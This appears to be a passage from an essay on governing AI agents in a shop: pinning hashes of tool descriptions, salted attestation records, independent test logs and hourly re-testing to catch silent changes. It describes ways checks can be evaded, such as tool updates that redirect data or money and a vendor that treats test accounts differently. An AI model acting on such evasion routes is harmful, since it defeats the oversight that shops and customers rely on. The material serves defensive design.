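When the shop approves a tool, it relies on a description of what the tool does and which inputs it accepts. Pinning ties the approval to that exact description. The shop saves a hash of the description, and before each session the agent's software compares it with a hash of the current description. If the hashes differ, the software blocks the tool until somebody approves the new description. The shop can include these hashes in its nightly attestation.

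With pinning, the Desktop Commander update that let agents choose a different command interpreter would have needed fresh approval.

But a hash also changes when a publisher corrects a spelling mistake, and people who get too many approval requests may stop reading them. The shop could ask only about important changes, such as a new input that decides where data goes. For the updates that Ameur and colleagues studied, this would cut requests by up to about four fifths compared with asking about every widened input. However, a program would have to sort the updates, and it might misclassify a dangerous one.

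Pinning a tool's description also doesn't detect changes to the program behind it. A remote refund tool could start sending money to a different account while its description stayed the same. The shop can also pin the program's hash if it runs the tool on its own computers, but it has to send test requests to check a remote tool.

*KYA* includes the list of tools in its hash, so adding a tool would trigger a review. Changing an existing tool's description would trigger one only if the shop had stored the full description in that list.

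### Objections and replies

A signed record can accurately describe a bad setting. If the shop lets trainees issue unlimited refunds, its signature is as valid as it would be under a careful policy. The best remedy is to sign a comparison of the setting with a written rule, such as "a supervisor approves every refund above 50 euros", and to name the person who approved that rule. Readers can then judge the rule, which they can't do with only a hash.

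A vendor also has a reason to vouch for itself. In the Amazon Quick case, AWS could have signed an accurate copy of a customer's permission profile every day while its server ignored the restriction on chat agents. It would help if the vendor signed the software version, the shop or an outside tester signed the test results, and someone else ran the log. SCITT allows this because the signer can be an independent reviewer. Fog Security's failed test would then have appeared in the same log as AWS's statement, where customers could have seen the contradiction. A dishonest vendor might still recognize test accounts and treat them differently, so some tests should come from ordinary accounts at irregular times.

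Publishing settings could also help attackers, for example by showing them which refunds nobody reviews. The shop can publish only the hash and show the settings to its auditor, but a plain hash can still give away a secret that has few possible values. Suppose an attacker knows every setting except the refund limit, which is a whole number of euros from 1 to 1,000. The attacker can hash all 1,000 versions and see which one matches. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this:

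h = hash(random number + settings)

The shop gives the random number only to people allowed to see the settings. Everyone else can rely on a summary signed by the auditor. SLSA has a format for such summaries, which lets a software producer show that somebody has verified its build process while keeping the details confidential. Readers of the summary have to trust whoever did the checking.

The objection that a record may be out of date within hours is harder to answer. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) argue that a financial institution can't truthfully attest that it governs its agents unless its inventory shows their current tools, dependencies and test status. A provider can change the underlying model overnight without the customer doing anything. They propose logging each passed test with the time, the version of the test suite and a hash of the agent's instructions.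 An agent's approval could then lapse if its behavior drifts, if another agent it depends on fails, or if the provider reports a new model version. They illustrate the idea with a simulation of 17 agents. On a real platform, their check for new models would miss any that the provider didn't report.

Frequent testing shortens the delay in detecting a change but doesn't remove it. If a change arrives at a random time, nightly tests find it after 12 hours on average, and hourly tests after 30 minutes. Running the shop's 32 tests every hour would take 768 requests a day. The shop could instead run only the refund tests hourly and have its payment system stop automatic refunds whenever the latest successful test is more than an hour old. The agent could keep reading customer records as long as the previous night's tests passed.

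Two matching records also don't prove that nothing changed between them, since a vendor can make a change and then reverse it, as Anthropic did with unattended Claude Code runs. In a dispute about one refund, the shop would want records from shortly before and shortly after the refund. With hourly tests, those records would be at most an hour apart.
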